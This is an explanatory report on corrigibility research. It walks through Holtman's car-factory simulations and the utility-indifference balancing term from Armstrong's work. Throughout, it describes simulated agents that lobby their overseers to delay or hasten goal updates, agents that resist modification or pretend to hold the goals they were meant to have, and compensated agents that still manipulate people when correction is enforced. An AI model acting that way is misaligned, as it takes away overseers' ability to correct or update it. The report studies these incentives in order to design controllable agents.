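# Why an AI agent compensated for goal changes can still want to manipulate the people who make them

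## Why an agent resists having its goals changed

An AI agent is corrigible if it does not resist or manipulate authorised people when they correct it, give it a new goal or switch it off. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) introduced the notion into AI safety research and left open how to build such an agent. In much of the work since then, researchers define a small artificial world mathematically, place in it an agent whose goal is a formula, and compute what the agent does when people are about to change that formula. One family of designs compensates the agent for every change of goal, so that it loses nothing by the change. Koen Holtman found in 2020 that such an agent can still gain by manipulating the people who make the change, even when the compensation works exactly as specified. This report starts with the uncompensated agent, because the compensation is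 meant to correct that agent's behaviour.

### Reward, value and policy

At each time step in these models, the world is in some state $s$, the agent takes an action $a$, and the world moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$. The argument relies mainly on five further terms.

- A reward is the number of points the agent earns in one step, and it depends on the states before and after: $R(s, s')$.
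- Discounting makes later points count for less. A factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 multiplies a reward once for every step of waiting, so the agent's total is $\sum_t \gamma^t R_t$.
- A policy is a rule that fixes the agent's action in every state: $\pi(s) = a$.
- The value function gives the discounted total that the agent can expect from a state onwards if it follows a given policy: $V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R_t \mid s_0 = s, \pi\right]$.
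- An optimal policy does at least as well as every other policy from every state: $V^{\pi^*}(s) \geq V^{\pi}(s)$ for all $\pi$ and $s$. Its value is written $V^*(s)$ for short.

Holtman's simulations use $\gamma = 0.9$, at which a point ten steps away is worth about 0.35 of a point now. His agents are optimal-policy agents, which means they know exactly how their world behaves, including the people in it, and always take the action with the highest expected total. They have nothing to learn, so neither mistaken beliefs nor bad habits from training can explain their behavior. Saying that such an agent "has an incentive" to do something means only that the action leads to a higher expected total.

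### The argument for protecting a goal

Omohundro (2008) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that almost all sufficiently advanced systems will protect their utility functions from modification. (A utility function scores whole courses of events; here it is the discounted total of the rewards.) An agent chooses its actions by how well they serve its present goal. If people replace that goal, the agent will work for something else from then on, and the present goal will usually fare worse. The agent therefore has a reason to prevent the replacement, even if nobody programmed it to want to preserve itself. In the transcript of a conference talk, *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) gave the example of a chess-playing robot. If the robot cares only about chess, it will try to stop people from unplugging it, because it can't play chess once unplugged.

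Understanding that its programmers made a mistake does not make an agent more willing to have its goals changed. Soares and colleagues consider an agent that maximises some function $U$ and then learns that its programmers meant to give it $U^*$. The agent still judges the switch to $U^*$ by $U$, its only standard, and by that standard the switch is usually bad. Knowing what the programmers wanted may even make things worse, because the agent then knows which goals it would have to pretend to have.

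The "almost" in Omohundro's claim covers three cases that he lists in the talk, none of which has much to do with a programmer who wants to fix a bug. A utility function might refer to itself and reward the agent for storing a different one. It might take up so much memory that the agent gains by deleting the unused parts. Or an agent in a conflict might give itself a desire for revenge even when revenge would harm it, and show this to its opponents to deter them.

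A more important condition concerns how the agent evaluates its own future. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalized the argument in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* and concluded that self-modification is harmless only if the agent anticipates its effects and judges the future by its current utility function. They describe a chess agent that finds a bug in its text interface that lets it set its own utility to a constant 1. An agent that judged the future by whatever utility function it would have at that time would make the change, because it would expect a perfect score. Only agents that judge the future by their current utility function preserve their goals in Omohundro's sense, and this distinction matters for the car factory below.

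### What corrigibility requires

Omohundro called these tendencies drives because they are present "unless explicitly counteracted". Soares and colleagues asked what counteracting them would involve, and chose a simple case, an agent with a shutdown button. They wanted a utility function that meets five requirements.

1. It gives the agent an incentive to shut down when people press the button.
2. It gives the agent no incentive to prevent people from pressing the button.
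3. It gives the agent no incentive to press the button itself or to cause anyone else to press it.
4. It gives the agent an incentive to build sub-agents and successors only insofar as these obey shutdown commands too.
5. In all other respects the agent pursues its normal goal.

In 2015 they knew of no design that met all five. Nayebi (2026) still defines corrigibility by paraphrasing the list. Carey and Everitt (2023) give a shorter version in *Human Control*, in which the agent follows a human overseer's instructions without inappropriately influencing the overseer.

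Switching an agent off is a crude form of correction, but the same requirements apply to gentler corrections if we replace "press the button" with "change the goal". The second and third requirements are in tension, because an agent that expects to lose from a change has an incentive to block it, while an agent that expects to gain has an incentive to provoke it. For example, an agent that would gain from being shut down but cannot reach its own button can do something harmful enough that people rush to press it.

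### The car factory

*AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (Holtman, 2020) describes an agent that runs a factory for 25 time steps. The agent's reward has two layers. A payload reward function defines the current goal, and people can replace it through an input terminal. A container reward function, fixed for the agent's whole life, scores each step using the payload reward function currently in the terminal. The baseline agent's container reward function does only this.

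The first payload gives 2 points for a new petrol car and 1 for a new electric car. Later, the people worry about global warming and upload a payload that lowers the score for a petrol car to −2 and keeps the score for an electric car at 1. Holtman marks this update with a # in his records of the agent's actions. At each step, the agent has three options.

| Action | Symbol | Points under the first payload | Points under the later payload |
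|---|---|---|---|
| Build 10 petrol cars | p | 20 | −20 |
| Build 10 electric cars | e | 10 | 10 |
| Build 9 petrol cars and lobby for a later update | > | 18 | −18 |

If the agent doesn't lobby the people, they make the update just after its sixth step. Each lobbying step postpones the update by $L$ steps, where $L$ is the agent's lobbying power. $L$ reflects the agent's skill, the gaps in any rules against lobbying, and how well the people and their institutions can resist.

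The agent can earn at most 20 points a step before the update and 10 a step after it, so each step of delay is worth 10 points. A step of lobbying lowers its score by 2. When $L = 0$, lobbying has no effect, and the agent builds petrol cars for six steps, receives the update and switches to electric cars at once. When lobbying has any effect, the agent lobbies. At $L = 0.2$, it spends its sixth step lobbying and gains one more step of petrol production, because the simulation rounds a fraction of a step's delay up to a whole step.

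At $L = 0.6$, the best plan is to build petrol cars in the first step, lobby for the next twelve, and build petrol cars once more. The update then arrives after step fourteen instead of step six. The discounted total is about 157 points, compared with about 140 without lobbying. Delaying the update by one more step would take two more lobbying steps, including one in the first step, where discounting doesn't reduce the points lost by lobbying. The agent would then lose more points than it gained from the extra delay.

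When the agent has more power, the people lose control of the update's date altogether. At $L = 1$ the agent lobbies in nineteen steps and delays the update until the factory's last step, when it no longer matters. At $L = 2$ the agent needs to lobby only every other step to prevent the update entirely. At $L = 5$ it needs only four lobbying steps, and gives up four petrol cars out of a possible 250. The amount of lobbying is therefore a poor guide to the harm, because the agent that lobbies least here also gives up the fewest cars to defeat the people.

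The baseline agent meets the first of the five requirements and fails the second, but its motive differs slightly from the one in Omohundro's argument. The goal it can be said to keep is the container, which does not itself favour petrol cars and gives whatever reward the loaded payload gives. The baseline agent therefore treats its payload much as the chess agent with the buggy interface treated its utility, because it counts any payload that gives more reward as an improvement. An agent permanently committed to the first payload would also lobby in this factory, since it too counts ten electric cars as 10 points. The two agents would behave differently if the people offered a payload with higher rewards. The committed agent would still resist the change, while the baseline agent would try to hurry the people along. At the extreme, as Holtman points out, the baseline agent has an incentive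 to manipulate people into uploading a payload that returns an infinite reward in every step.

### Tuning the reward by hand

Soares and colleagues think that penalizing the agent for manipulation is generally an unsatisfactory remedy. The penalty depends on a definition of deception or manipulation, and an agent with an incentive to deceive will look for ways of influencing people that the definition misses. Even if it finds none, the programmers have built a machine that searches for ways to harm them. Holtman makes the same objection in his own setting, where an agent offered an infinite reward has every incentive to find the loophole.

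A better idea is to remove what the agent gains. In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020), people announce their change of mind by pressing a button that ends petrol production, and the agent has an extra action that makes the press happen earlier, again by giving up one car. Holtman fixed $L$ at 0.6 and varied the reward for an electric car after the press from 0.5 to 3.5. The agent lobbied for delay at 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, did not lobby at 2.0, and lobbied for an earlier press at 2.5, 3.0 and 3.5.

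At a reward of 2.0 points per car, ten electric cars earn the same 20 points as ten petrol cars did before, so the timing of the press makes no difference to the agent and lobbying would only lose it a car. Holtman tested values half a point apart, but any reward from about 1.8 to a little under 2.5 would also stop this agent from lobbying, because the possible gain would not make up for the cars it gave up. If lobbying didn't reduce the number of cars the agent could build, 2.0 would be the only safe value.

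Soares and colleagues had proved the same thing about shutdown. Suppose an agent earns 100 points if nobody presses the button and some fixed reward $c$ if somebody does, with even odds. Suppose also that by giving up 1 of those 100 points, it can shift the probability of a press by 25 percentage points in either direction. The agent will then act to prevent the press when $c$ is below 97, act to cause it when $c$ is above 101, and leave the people alone in between. Soares and colleagues prove in two theorems that such thresholds exist whenever the agent can influence the press by giving up some reward, and they add that the safe range narrows as the agent has to give up less. A more capable agent can presumably manipulate people while giving up less, so a rough estimate of the right $c$ is more likely to miss the safe range.

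The designer therefore has to set the reward correctly before switching the agent on. This is easy in the car factory, because the output per step never varies and the designer knows in advance which goal the people will want next. In other settings, the designer may have no idea what the agent's normal goal will be worth when the correction comes. That value can also change while the agent is running. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that starts out indifferent to shutdown and then wins the lottery. It now has more to lose, so it has an incentive to protect itself. An agent whose prospects collapse has an incentive to get itself shut down and collect the fixed reward.

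Programmers replace a goal because they have discovered something wrong with it, so they will often choose the new goal and its reward only at the time of the change. Holtman objects that the agent can then lobby them over what the update contains, instead of when it happens. If the agent persuades them to award 3 points for each electric car, it earns 30 points a step for the rest of the factory's life, compared with 20 from honest petrol production. Holtman adopts a solution from Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the 2015 paper, in which the agent's own reward function computes the compensation at the moment of the change, as a balancing term.

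## The balancing term and what it provably achieves

The idea behind the balancing term began with a thought experiment in *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010), in which a person holds a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint that it has turned against people. A very capable AI would take control of the detonator, or of the person, before doing anything suspicious. But if the AI valued being blown up exactly as much as succeeding, it would have no reason to take control of either. It would probably leave the detonator alone, because a simpler plan is less likely to fail.

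People could set the two values equal by hand if they knew what success was worth to the AI. Armstrong assumed that they don't, because the AI's utility function $u$ is too complicated for them to follow. His method has the utility function work out the correction itself. A random event $X$, for instance a quantum measurement, decides whether the explosives go off, and people arrange for this to be almost certain. Among all possible worlds with the same history up to $X$, let $E_1$ be those in which the explosives go off and $E_0$ those in which they don't. $U(E_1)$ and $U(E_0)$ are the expected utilities of the two groups. In the worlds of $E_1$, Armstrong replaces $u$ with

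$$v = u - U(E_1) + U(E_0).$$

The expected value of $v$ over $E_1$ is $U(E_1) - U(E_1) + U(E_0)$, which simplifies to $U(E_0)$. The AI therefore expects the same utility whether or not the explosives go off. If destruction was worth 0 and survival 100, destruction is now also worth 100, and nobody had to know either number in advance.

Armstrong's correction changes what the AI values and leaves its beliefs accurate. The AI behaves as if the shutdown could never work, because it values every world in which the shutdown works as if the shutdown had failed. In *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, Armstrong (2015) objected to the alternative of making the AI believe that nobody will ever press the button, because this belief is hard to define and giving a false belief to a potential superintelligence could have unpredictable effects.

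In the same paper, Armstrong extended the method from shutdown to changes of goal. An agent with utility function $u$ receives a signal to adopt $v$, and there is a tiny chance that something blocks the signal for good. If the signal gets through, the agent's utility function becomes

$$v - E(v \mid u \to v) + E(u \mid u \to u),$$

plus constants left over from earlier changes. The middle term takes away what the agent expects to gain under the new goal, and the last term gives it what it would have expected under the old goal if the signal had failed. Armstrong proved that this agent pursues $u$ alone before the change and $v$ alone afterwards, and gains nothing by blocking or encouraging the change. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, call this a "seamless transition" and list it among three aims of such methods. The other two are to make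 rewards depend on an event without motivating the agent to manipulate its probability, and to make the agent act as if an event could never happen.

The last term of the formula is hard to compute for an agent that knows its world perfectly. The term depends on what the agent would expect if the signal failed, and an agent that is certain the signal will get through has to divide zero by zero to calculate that. Armstrong saw this difficulty in 2010 and recommended a quantum measurement partly because of it. Soares and colleagues tried a related formula in 2015, but it gave their agent new reasons to manipulate its button. Holtman replaced the conditional expectations with two value functions, which give what an agent with the old goal and an agent with the new goal could each earn from the state the world is in when the change arrives. Both values are defined even if the agent is certain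 about what will happen.

### How the container reward function works

In his 2020 design, Holtman splits every state of the world into three parts, written together as $ipx$.

- $i$ is the input signal, the digital value that reaches the agent's computing core from the terminal. It contains the current payload reward function.
- $p$ is the value that $i$ had one step earlier.
- $x$ is everything else, including the people's minds and the terminal as a physical object.

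The terminal has to keep $p$ correct. Holtman calls this condition C1:

$$P(i'p'x' \mid ipx, a) > 0 \;\Rightarrow\; p' = i \qquad \text{(C1)}$$

In words, the "previous signal" in the next step is always the signal of this step. The agent needs $p$ to notice an update, because $i$ and $p$ differ only in the step right after the people have changed the payload. The container reward function treats that step differently from all others:

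$$R_{sl}(ipx, i'p'x') = \begin{cases} i(x,x') + B(ipx) & \text{if } i \neq p \\ i(x,x') & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $B$ is the balancing term:

$$B(ipx) = V^*_{[p]}(ipx) - V^*_{[i]}(ipx)$$

The term $i(x,x')$ is the ordinary reward, which the current payload computes from the change in the rest of the world. It is the only reward the baseline agent gets. The term $V^*_{[p]}(ipx)$ is the total discounted reward that an agent with an optimal policy could earn from this state if the old payload computed its reward forever, regardless of what later came through the terminal. Adding this term compensates the agent for losing the old goal. The term $V^*_{[i]}(ipx)$ is the same calculation for the new payload, and subtracting it cancels whatever the agent can expect to earn from the new goal.

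In the car factory, the people make their update after the sixth step, when nineteen steps remain. If the agent could go on building petrol cars under the first payload, it would earn 20 points a step, or about 173 points after discounting. Building ten electric cars a step under the later payload earns it only about 86.5 points after discounting, so the balancing term adds about 86.5 points in the seventh step. This brings the agent's total from the update onwards to about 173 points, the same as if nobody had touched the terminal.

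The agent also can't profit from making the update's payload more generous, because the compensation falls by as much as the payload's value rises. Suppose the agent could persuade the people to award 3 points for each electric car. The new payload would be worth about 259.5 points, and the balancing term would become a deduction of about 86.5, so the agent would again end up with 173.

Holtman ran this agent, the balanced agent, in the factory at eight levels of lobbying power: 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1, 2 and 5. At every level it built petrol cars for six steps, received the update and switched to electric cars, without lobbying once. Its total over the factory's life, counted from the first step, is about 185.6 points regardless of when the update arrives. A lobbying action in the sixth step would lower the total by a little over one point and gain nothing. In Holtman's earlier version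 with a button, the balanced agent did not lobby in either direction at any of the five levels he tested.

The balancing term protects the people's control over the agent, but this doesn't always protect the people themselves. In Holtman's example, if they change their minds again after the update and go back to petrol cars, the balanced agent builds them, even though this makes runaway global warming more likely.

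### Why the agent acts as if its payload will never change

The factory is only one world, and a design could pass this test by luck. Holtman therefore proved a general property of the balanced agent, which he calls S1:

$$\pi^*_{sl}(ipx) = \pi^*_{[i]}(ipx) \quad \text{for every state } ipx, \text{ if C1 holds} \qquad \text{(S1)}$$

The left side is the action of the balanced agent. The right side is the action of an agent that the present payload $i$ scores forever, so no update can change what it works for. According to S1, the two agents always choose the same action. The only difference is that the balanced agent starts imitating a different agent when an update arrives.

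S1 explains the result using the factory example. An agent with a permanent petrol payload expects to build petrol cars until the last step, so it would gain nothing by lobbying to postpone an update that can't affect it, and would build one car fewer. The committed agent described earlier also cared only about the first payload, but it expected the people to succeed in making it build electric cars.

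The proof is by induction on the number of steps the agent has left. Let $V^{[n]}$ be the value for an agent with exactly $n$ steps to go, and let the balancing term look ahead over the same number of steps. The proof relies on an intermediate claim:

$$V^{[n]}_{sl}(ipx) = V^{[n]}_{[p]}(ipx)$$

That is, the balanced agent can expect exactly what an agent with the *previous* payload could expect. In most steps $p$ and $i$ are the same, so the claim is surprising only for the step right after an update.

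With no steps left, both sides are zero and the claim is true. Now assume that it holds for $n$ steps, and consider a balanced agent with $n+1$ steps left. It chooses its action to maximise

$$\sum_{i'p'x'} P(i'p'x' \mid ipx, a)\left( i(x,x') + V^{[n+1]}_{[p]}(ipx) - V^{[n+1]}_{[i]}(ipx) + \gamma V^{[n]}_{sl}(i'p'x') \right).$$

Holtman can include the balancing term in every step here, because its two parts cancel when $i = p$. The rest takes four moves.

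1. By the assumption, the agent's value in the next state, $V^{[n]}_{sl}(i'p'x')$, equals $V^{[n]}_{[p']}(i'p'x')$.
2. By C1, $p'$ is the same as $i$, so this value equals $V^{[n]}_{[i]}(i'p'x')$. Whatever the people upload next, the agent values its future by the payload it has now.
3. The two parts of the balancing term depend only on the present state. They add the same amount to every action, so they can't affect which action is best, and we can take them out of the maximisation.
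4. What remains is $i(x,x') + \gamma V^{[n]}_{[i]}(i'p'x')$, which is exactly what an agent with the permanent payload $i$ maximises. The two agents therefore choose the same action.

The maximum of the remaining expression is $V^{[n+1]}_{[i]}(ipx)$. Adding the balancing term back gives

$$V^{[n+1]}_{[i]}(ipx) + V^{[n+1]}_{[p]}(ipx) - V^{[n+1]}_{[i]}(ipx) = V^{[n+1]}_{[p]}(ipx),$$

so the claim holds for $n+1$ steps as well, and therefore for any number.

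For an agent without a fixed lifetime, Holtman lets $n$ grow without limit and gets $V^*_{sl} = V^*_{[p]}$. One later line of his appendix has $V^*_{[i]}$ instead, apparently by mistake. If the agent's value in the step after an update were $V^*_{[i]}$, it would depend on the new payload, and the agent would again have a reason to care which payload people upload.

The limit exists only if rewards don't grow too fast, which Holtman ensures by assuming they have a finite bound. The proof therefore covers a payload with enormous rewards, but not his extreme example of what the baseline agent would want, a payload with infinite rewards. In that case, the balancing term would have to cancel one infinite quantity against another.

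In S1, the agent's calculations contain an exact prediction of when the people will use the terminal, and in some corner cases this prediction influences what the agent does. Holtman therefore warns that it is not completely accurate to say the agent believes nobody will use the terminal. The agent's payload is permanent only in that the agent keeps scoring events by it. The people in its calculations still go to the terminal and upload a new one. In this factory the upload makes no difference, because the people do nothing further if the agent then fails to change its behaviour.

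### Indifference to the signal

Under Holtman's second property, S2, the balanced agent is indifferent to who or what controls the terminal's output, meaning the future values of $i$ and $p$, provided that C1 and a further condition, C2, hold.

To make "indifferent" precise, he compares two worlds that differ only in how the next input signal comes about. In both, he separates the probability of the next state into a part for the signal and a part for the rest of the world:

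$$P^k(i'p'x' \mid ipx, a) = P^{Ik}(i' \mid ipx, a)\, P^X(x' \mid ipx, a) \quad \text{if } p' = i, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

The index $k$ is 1 or 2. In world 1, for example, the signal might follow the people's decisions, and in world 2 it might come from a random number generator. S2 requires the balanced agent to choose the same action in both worlds whenever it is in the same state:

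$$\pi^{*1}_{sl}(ipx) = \pi^{*2}_{sl}(ipx) \qquad \text{(S2)}$$

C2 requires that the signal has no direct effect on the rest of the world:

$$P^X(x' \mid i_1 p_1 x, a) = P^X(x' \mid i_2 p_2 x, a) \qquad \text{(C2)}$$

If somebody could change only the value inside the computing core, then under C2 the rest of the world would go on exactly as before until the new value made the agent act differently.

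The proof of S2 starts from S1, the result that the balanced agent acts in each world like an agent with the permanent payload $i$. That payload scores only changes in $x$. By C2, the next $x$ depends on the present $x$ and on the action, but not on the signal. The signal's probabilities therefore enter the agent's expected total only through their sum over all possible next signals, $\sum_{i'} P^{Ik}(i' \mid ipx, a)$, which is 1 in both worlds. A second induction shows the same for every later step. Since the signal's probabilities drop out, it can't matter to the agent what determines them.

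S2 is narrower than its wording may suggest. It covers the signals $i$ and $p$, which are digital copies inside the computing core, but not $x$, which includes the people who decide what to upload and the terminal they type on. Holtman points out that an agent could satisfy S2 and still dismantle the terminal for spare parts to fix a broken sensor. Armstrong raised the same concern about his indifferent AI, which has no motive to disable its shutdown button but may still take the button apart for raw materials.

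Holtman also finds C2 hard to translate into physical terms. A sensor outside the core that directly measured the $i$ used inside it could violate C2. A sensor that measured the signals inside the terminal would not, even if they always matched $i$ perfectly. This makes him doubt whether anyone could map the agent in the model cleanly onto a real machine. (He also describes a learning version, in which the agent's own model of the world satisfies both conditions by construction.)

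He accepts these limits because penalties for manipulation have the loopholes described earlier. A sensor can detect a broken vase, and perhaps a robot restraining a person heading to the terminal, but no sensor could detect every kind of unwanted influence on people. The balancing term needs only the current and previous input signals, which are easy to supply.

### Bureaucratic blindness

An agent that plans as if its goal will never change will also prepare badly for the change. This follows from Armstrong's 2015 proof. He considers an agent that can increase the expected value of $u$ by $a$ now or by $b$ later, but whose goal will change to $v$ before then. If $b$ is larger, the agent waits, and so never acts. Armstrong also notes that such an agent would sacrifice anything it may value in the future for a tiny gain now. He regards this as a necessary, though possibly undesirable, feature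 of indifference.

Holtman calls the effect bureaucratic blindness and demonstrates it with an investment. In one particular step, the agent can stop production to build extra equipment, which lets it make 16 petrol cars per step instead of 10 from then on. The investment loses 20 points at once and brings in 12 more in each later step of petrol production, so with discounting the gains just make up for the loss after two such steps. The people still make their update after step six.

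| Step in which it can invest | Does it invest? | Steps in which it uses the equipment | Petrol cars built before the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | yes | 3 | 68 |
| 4 | yes | 2 | 62 |
| 5 | yes | 1 | 56 |
| 6 | yes | 0 | 50 |
| 7 | no | – | 60 |

When the opportunity to invest comes in step six, the agent gives up ten cars for equipment that it never uses, even though it knows the update is about to arrive. The balancing term is computed from the state of the factory at the update, and $V^*_{[p]}$ is higher for a factory with the extra equipment, so the agent is compensated for all the petrol cars it could have built with that equipment. The baseline agent invests only if it can at least break even before the update, and at a lobbying power of 0.2 it turns the investment down from step six onwards.

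The blindness also keeps the agent from investing in equipment that would be useful only later. In Holtman's button-based version, the agent could stop production in the third step to improve its electric line. Raising the line's capacity from 10 to 20 cars a step would have doubled output after the button press, but the agent declined because 20 electric cars earn no more than the 10 petrol cars it was already building. When the improved line could build 25 electric cars a step, the agent invested and switched to electric cars at once, before anyone had pressed the button.

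Holtman doesn't think this blindness is simply a defect. A well-run government agency keeps paying a subsidy until the day the rules change, even if its staff know the subsidy has failed. Companies often tell a project team to treat possible cancellation as outside its responsibility, and a team that plans on this basis puts no resources into lobbying management to keep the project going. In both cases, the people at the top keep control because those below them don't plan around their decisions. The comparison holds for lobbying, but a sensible manager would still stop a team from buying machines the day before its project ends.

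Neglected maintenance can do more damage than a wasted investment. In another version of the factory, the equipment for electric cars breaks beyond repair in step ten unless the agent interrupts production in step three to service it. The baseline agent does the maintenance because it expects to need the equipment, but the balanced agent doesn't. After receiving the update following step six, the balanced agent builds electric cars for three steps. People still have full control over its goal, but the factory can no longer pursue that goal and stands idle for the rest of its life.

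Holtman's remedy is a penalty in the first payload:

$$R_{PM}(x,x') = R_P(x,x') + \begin{cases} -10000 & \text{if } V^*_{[R_E]}(R_E R_E x) < 5 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

$R_P$ is the original petrol payload and $R_E$ the later one. The condition checks how many points an agent with the later payload could earn if it took over the factory in its present state. If that number is below 5, the factory has lost its ability to build electric cars, and the agent loses 10,000 points. The penalty works because, under S1, the agent plans as if $R_{PM}$ will score it forever, so it expects the penalty from step ten onwards and does the maintenance in step three. Holtman notes that in the button-based version, such a penalty creates no incentive to lobby, because its contribution doesn't depend on when the people press the button.

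This penalty protects only the ability to build electric cars. If the people might one day want the factory to make paperclips, they need another term for paperclips, and Holtman proposes a general version that adds up penalties over a set of possible future payloads. This brings back some of the guesswork of tuning rewards by hand, since somebody has to think of the possible goals in advance. But a poor guess now leaves the people with less flexibility and doesn't give the agent a reason to manipulate them. They can also correct the list of goals through the terminal if they do so before the equipment breaks.

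Compensating the agent a little less than fully also reduces the blindness. Holtman tried this in a factory where the agent could build a second petrol line, run by a sub-agent that either obeyed stop signals or ignored them. Both kinds were equally expensive. With full compensation and no penalty term, the agent was indifferent between them, even though a line that nobody could stop would keep building unwanted petrol cars after the button press. With 90 percent of the compensation, the agent chose the line that it could stop. But the button press now left it with a small loss, so it spent two steps lobbying for a delay.

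## The car factory in which the agent still lobbies

The balancing term gives the agent what it could have earned by ignoring an update. In the factory described so far, people would let the agent ignore the update, but real people would presumably step in. Holtman built a second toy world in which they do. In that world, the balanced agent sometimes lobbies to delay the update, even though the balancing term works as specified.

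### What the people do when an update fails

The second factory has the same two payloads and the same 25 steps, and the people still make their update after the sixth step if the agent doesn't lobby them. But they react differently if the update seems to have no effect. If they upload the electric payload and the factory keeps building petrol cars, they try the terminal again. When that changes nothing, they conclude that the system has developed a fault, and that the best way to correct it is to attack the factory and permanently disable equipment it needs for petrol cars. They leave the equipment for electric cars undamaged. Holtman marks this attack with an @. It normally comes after three steps of unwanted petrol production, but the agent can lobby to delay it, as it can with the update.

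The balanced agent never gives the people a reason to attack, because it switches to electric cars as soon as the update arrives. The attack happens only in the agent's calculation of the balancing term. To find $V^*_{[p]}$, the value of the old payload, the agent has to work out what would happen if that payload continued to score it. Holtman describes this as simulating a virtual future, in which a different agent takes over the factory, ignores the terminal and keeps building petrol cars. The simulated people attack because they behave as the real people would in that situation.

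After the attack, the agent in the virtual future can build only electric cars, which earn 10 points a step instead of 20 under the old payload. If the agent has no lobbying power, this lowers $V^*_{[p]}$ at the time of the update from about 173 points to about 113.6. The compensation falls by the same amount, from about 86.5 points to about 27.1.

The agent still receives exactly what it could have earned by ignoring the update. But ignoring an update now has a bad outcome, so the agent prefers that the people make the update later. The compensation covers three steps of undisturbed petrol production, starting whenever the update happens. If the update comes one step later, the agent gets one more step of real petrol production and then the same three steps of compensation.

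A landlord might pay departing tenants whatever they could have gained by refusing to leave. If the bailiffs always come three months after the notice, the payment covers three months in the flat. Every tenant leaves on the day of the notice and is no worse off than if they had refused. But they would all still prefer a later notice, so a tenant who can influence the landlord has a reason to do so.

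Holtman ran the balanced agent in this world at eleven levels of lobbying power. It lobbied to delay the update at the five levels from 0.4 to 0.8, but not at 0, 0.2, 0.3, 1, 2 or 5. At every level, it built only electric cars once the update had arrived. Because it is an optimal-policy agent, a mistaken belief about the people cannot explain the lobbying.

### A factory with ten steps

In a three-step illustration by Holtman, the people make their update after the first step and no attack follows. The agent's rewards, including the balancing term, total $20 + 20\gamma + 20\gamma^2$, the same as with no update. If the people attacked after one step of unwanted petrol production, the last term would fall to $10\gamma^2$, and an update would leave the agent about 8 points worse off than no update.

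A slightly longer example shows how this loss leads the agent to lobby. It uses Holtman's payloads and container reward function, though the example itself is not his. The factory runs for ten steps without discounting, and the people make their update after step 3. The agent can lobby only in step 1, by giving up one petrol car to delay the update by one step. If the factory kept building petrol cars after the update, the people would attack after three more steps.

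If the agent doesn't lobby, it builds petrol cars for three steps and electric cars for seven. The balancing term arrives in step 4, when seven steps remain. In the virtual future, the old payload would give three steps of petrol production at 20 points and, after the attack, four steps of electric production at 10. The agent's total is

$$\underbrace{3 \times 20}_{\text{petrol}} + \underbrace{7 \times 10}_{\text{electric}} + \underbrace{(3 \times 20 + 4 \times 10)}_{V^*_{[p]}} - \underbrace{7 \times 10}_{V^*_{[i]}} = 160.$$

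If the agent lobbies in step 1, it earns 18 points in that step and then builds petrol cars for three more steps. The update arrives after step 4, when six steps remain, and the total is

$$\underbrace{18 + 3 \times 20}_{\text{petrol}} + \underbrace{6 \times 10}_{\text{electric}} + \underbrace{(3 \times 20 + 3 \times 10)}_{V^*_{[p]}} - \underbrace{6 \times 10}_{V^*_{[i]}} = 168.$$

Lobbying gains the agent a net 8 points. The agent loses 2 points for the car it doesn't build but gains 10 because one more step counts as petrol production.

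In both sums, the points for real electric cars cancel against $V^*_{[i]}$, because the balancing term subtracts exactly what the agent earns from the new payload. This leaves the points for petrol production before the update plus the value of the virtual future after it. So the agent's choice in step 1 depends on how long petrol production would last if the agent disobeyed, which it never does, and not on anything that will really happen after the update.

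### Changing one ingredient at a time

Variations on the ten-step factory show which of its features create the incentive.

| Version | Total without lobbying | Total with lobbying | Does the agent lobby? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced agent, attack three steps after the update | 160 | 168 | yes |
| Balanced agent, no attack | 200 | 198 | no |
| Balanced agent, attack after step 6 whatever the date of the update | 160 | 158 | no |
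| Balanced agent, attack immediately after the update | 130 | 138 | yes |
| Baseline agent | 130 | 138 | yes |

Without the attack, the virtual future consists of petrol production until the last step. If the agent doesn't lobby, it earns 60 points before the update, 70 after it, and a balancing term of $140 - 70$, for a total of 200. If it lobbies, it earns 78 before the update, 60 after it, and a balancing term of $120 - 60$, for a total of 198. The agent loses one car by lobbying and gains nothing, as in Holtman's original factory.

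The agent lobbies only when the timing of the update determines when the people attack, because it can then postpone the attack by postponing the update. The prospect of losing the petrol line is not enough by itself. If the people attack after step 6 regardless of when the update happens, a delay gives the agent one more step of real petrol production but leaves one fewer step to compensate for. The balancing term falls from 30 points to 20, and the agent ends up 2 points worse off.

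The baseline agent gets no compensation. It earns $60 + 70 = 130$ points if it doesn't lobby and $78 + 60 = 138$ if it does. The balanced agent also gains 8 points from lobbying, but the baseline agent's gain is real, because it builds petrol cars for one more step before it has to switch to cars worth half as much. It would lobby whether or not the people were prepared to attack.

If the people attack the moment the update fails, the balanced agent's totals are the same as the baseline agent's. The old payload and the new one are then worth the same 70 points from the update onwards, so the balancing term is zero. The agent gets no compensation because it could not have kept its petrol production anyway. People who enforce their decisions quickly therefore remove the compensation that was meant to stop the agent from influencing those decisions.

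More patient people don't weaken the incentive here unless their patience outlasts the factory. If they wait six steps before attacking, the totals are 190 without lobbying and 198 with it, which is still a difference of 8. Only at seven steps or more, when an attack after the original update could no longer affect production, does the agent stop lobbying. (With discounting, a later attack matters less, so patience does help somewhat.)

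The people's reaction could also favour the old payload. Suppose they respond to the failed update by sending engineers instead of attackers, and after three steps the engineers' overhaul lets the factory build 12 petrol cars a step instead of 10. The balanced agent's total without lobbying is now 216. If it could bring the update forward by one step by giving up a car in step 1, its total would rise to 218, so it would lobby for an earlier update. Delaying the update would reduce the total to 210. The agent can therefore have an incentive to hasten or delay the update, depending on what the people would do about a factory that ignores them.

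Holtman's way of computing the compensation is probably not the cause. Armstrong's 2015 formula compensates the agent for what it would have expected if something had permanently blocked the signal. People would notice a blocked signal too, and might respond in the same way.

### Why more lobbying power can mean less lobbying

In Holtman's simulations, the agents that lobby have a moderate amount of power. What the agent can do in the virtual future helps explain why. There, it can also lobby to delay the attack, either before the update, by delaying the update itself, or after the update, by persuading the people to wait before attacking. In reality, the balanced agent copies only the first kind of lobbying, because it obeys once the update has arrived.

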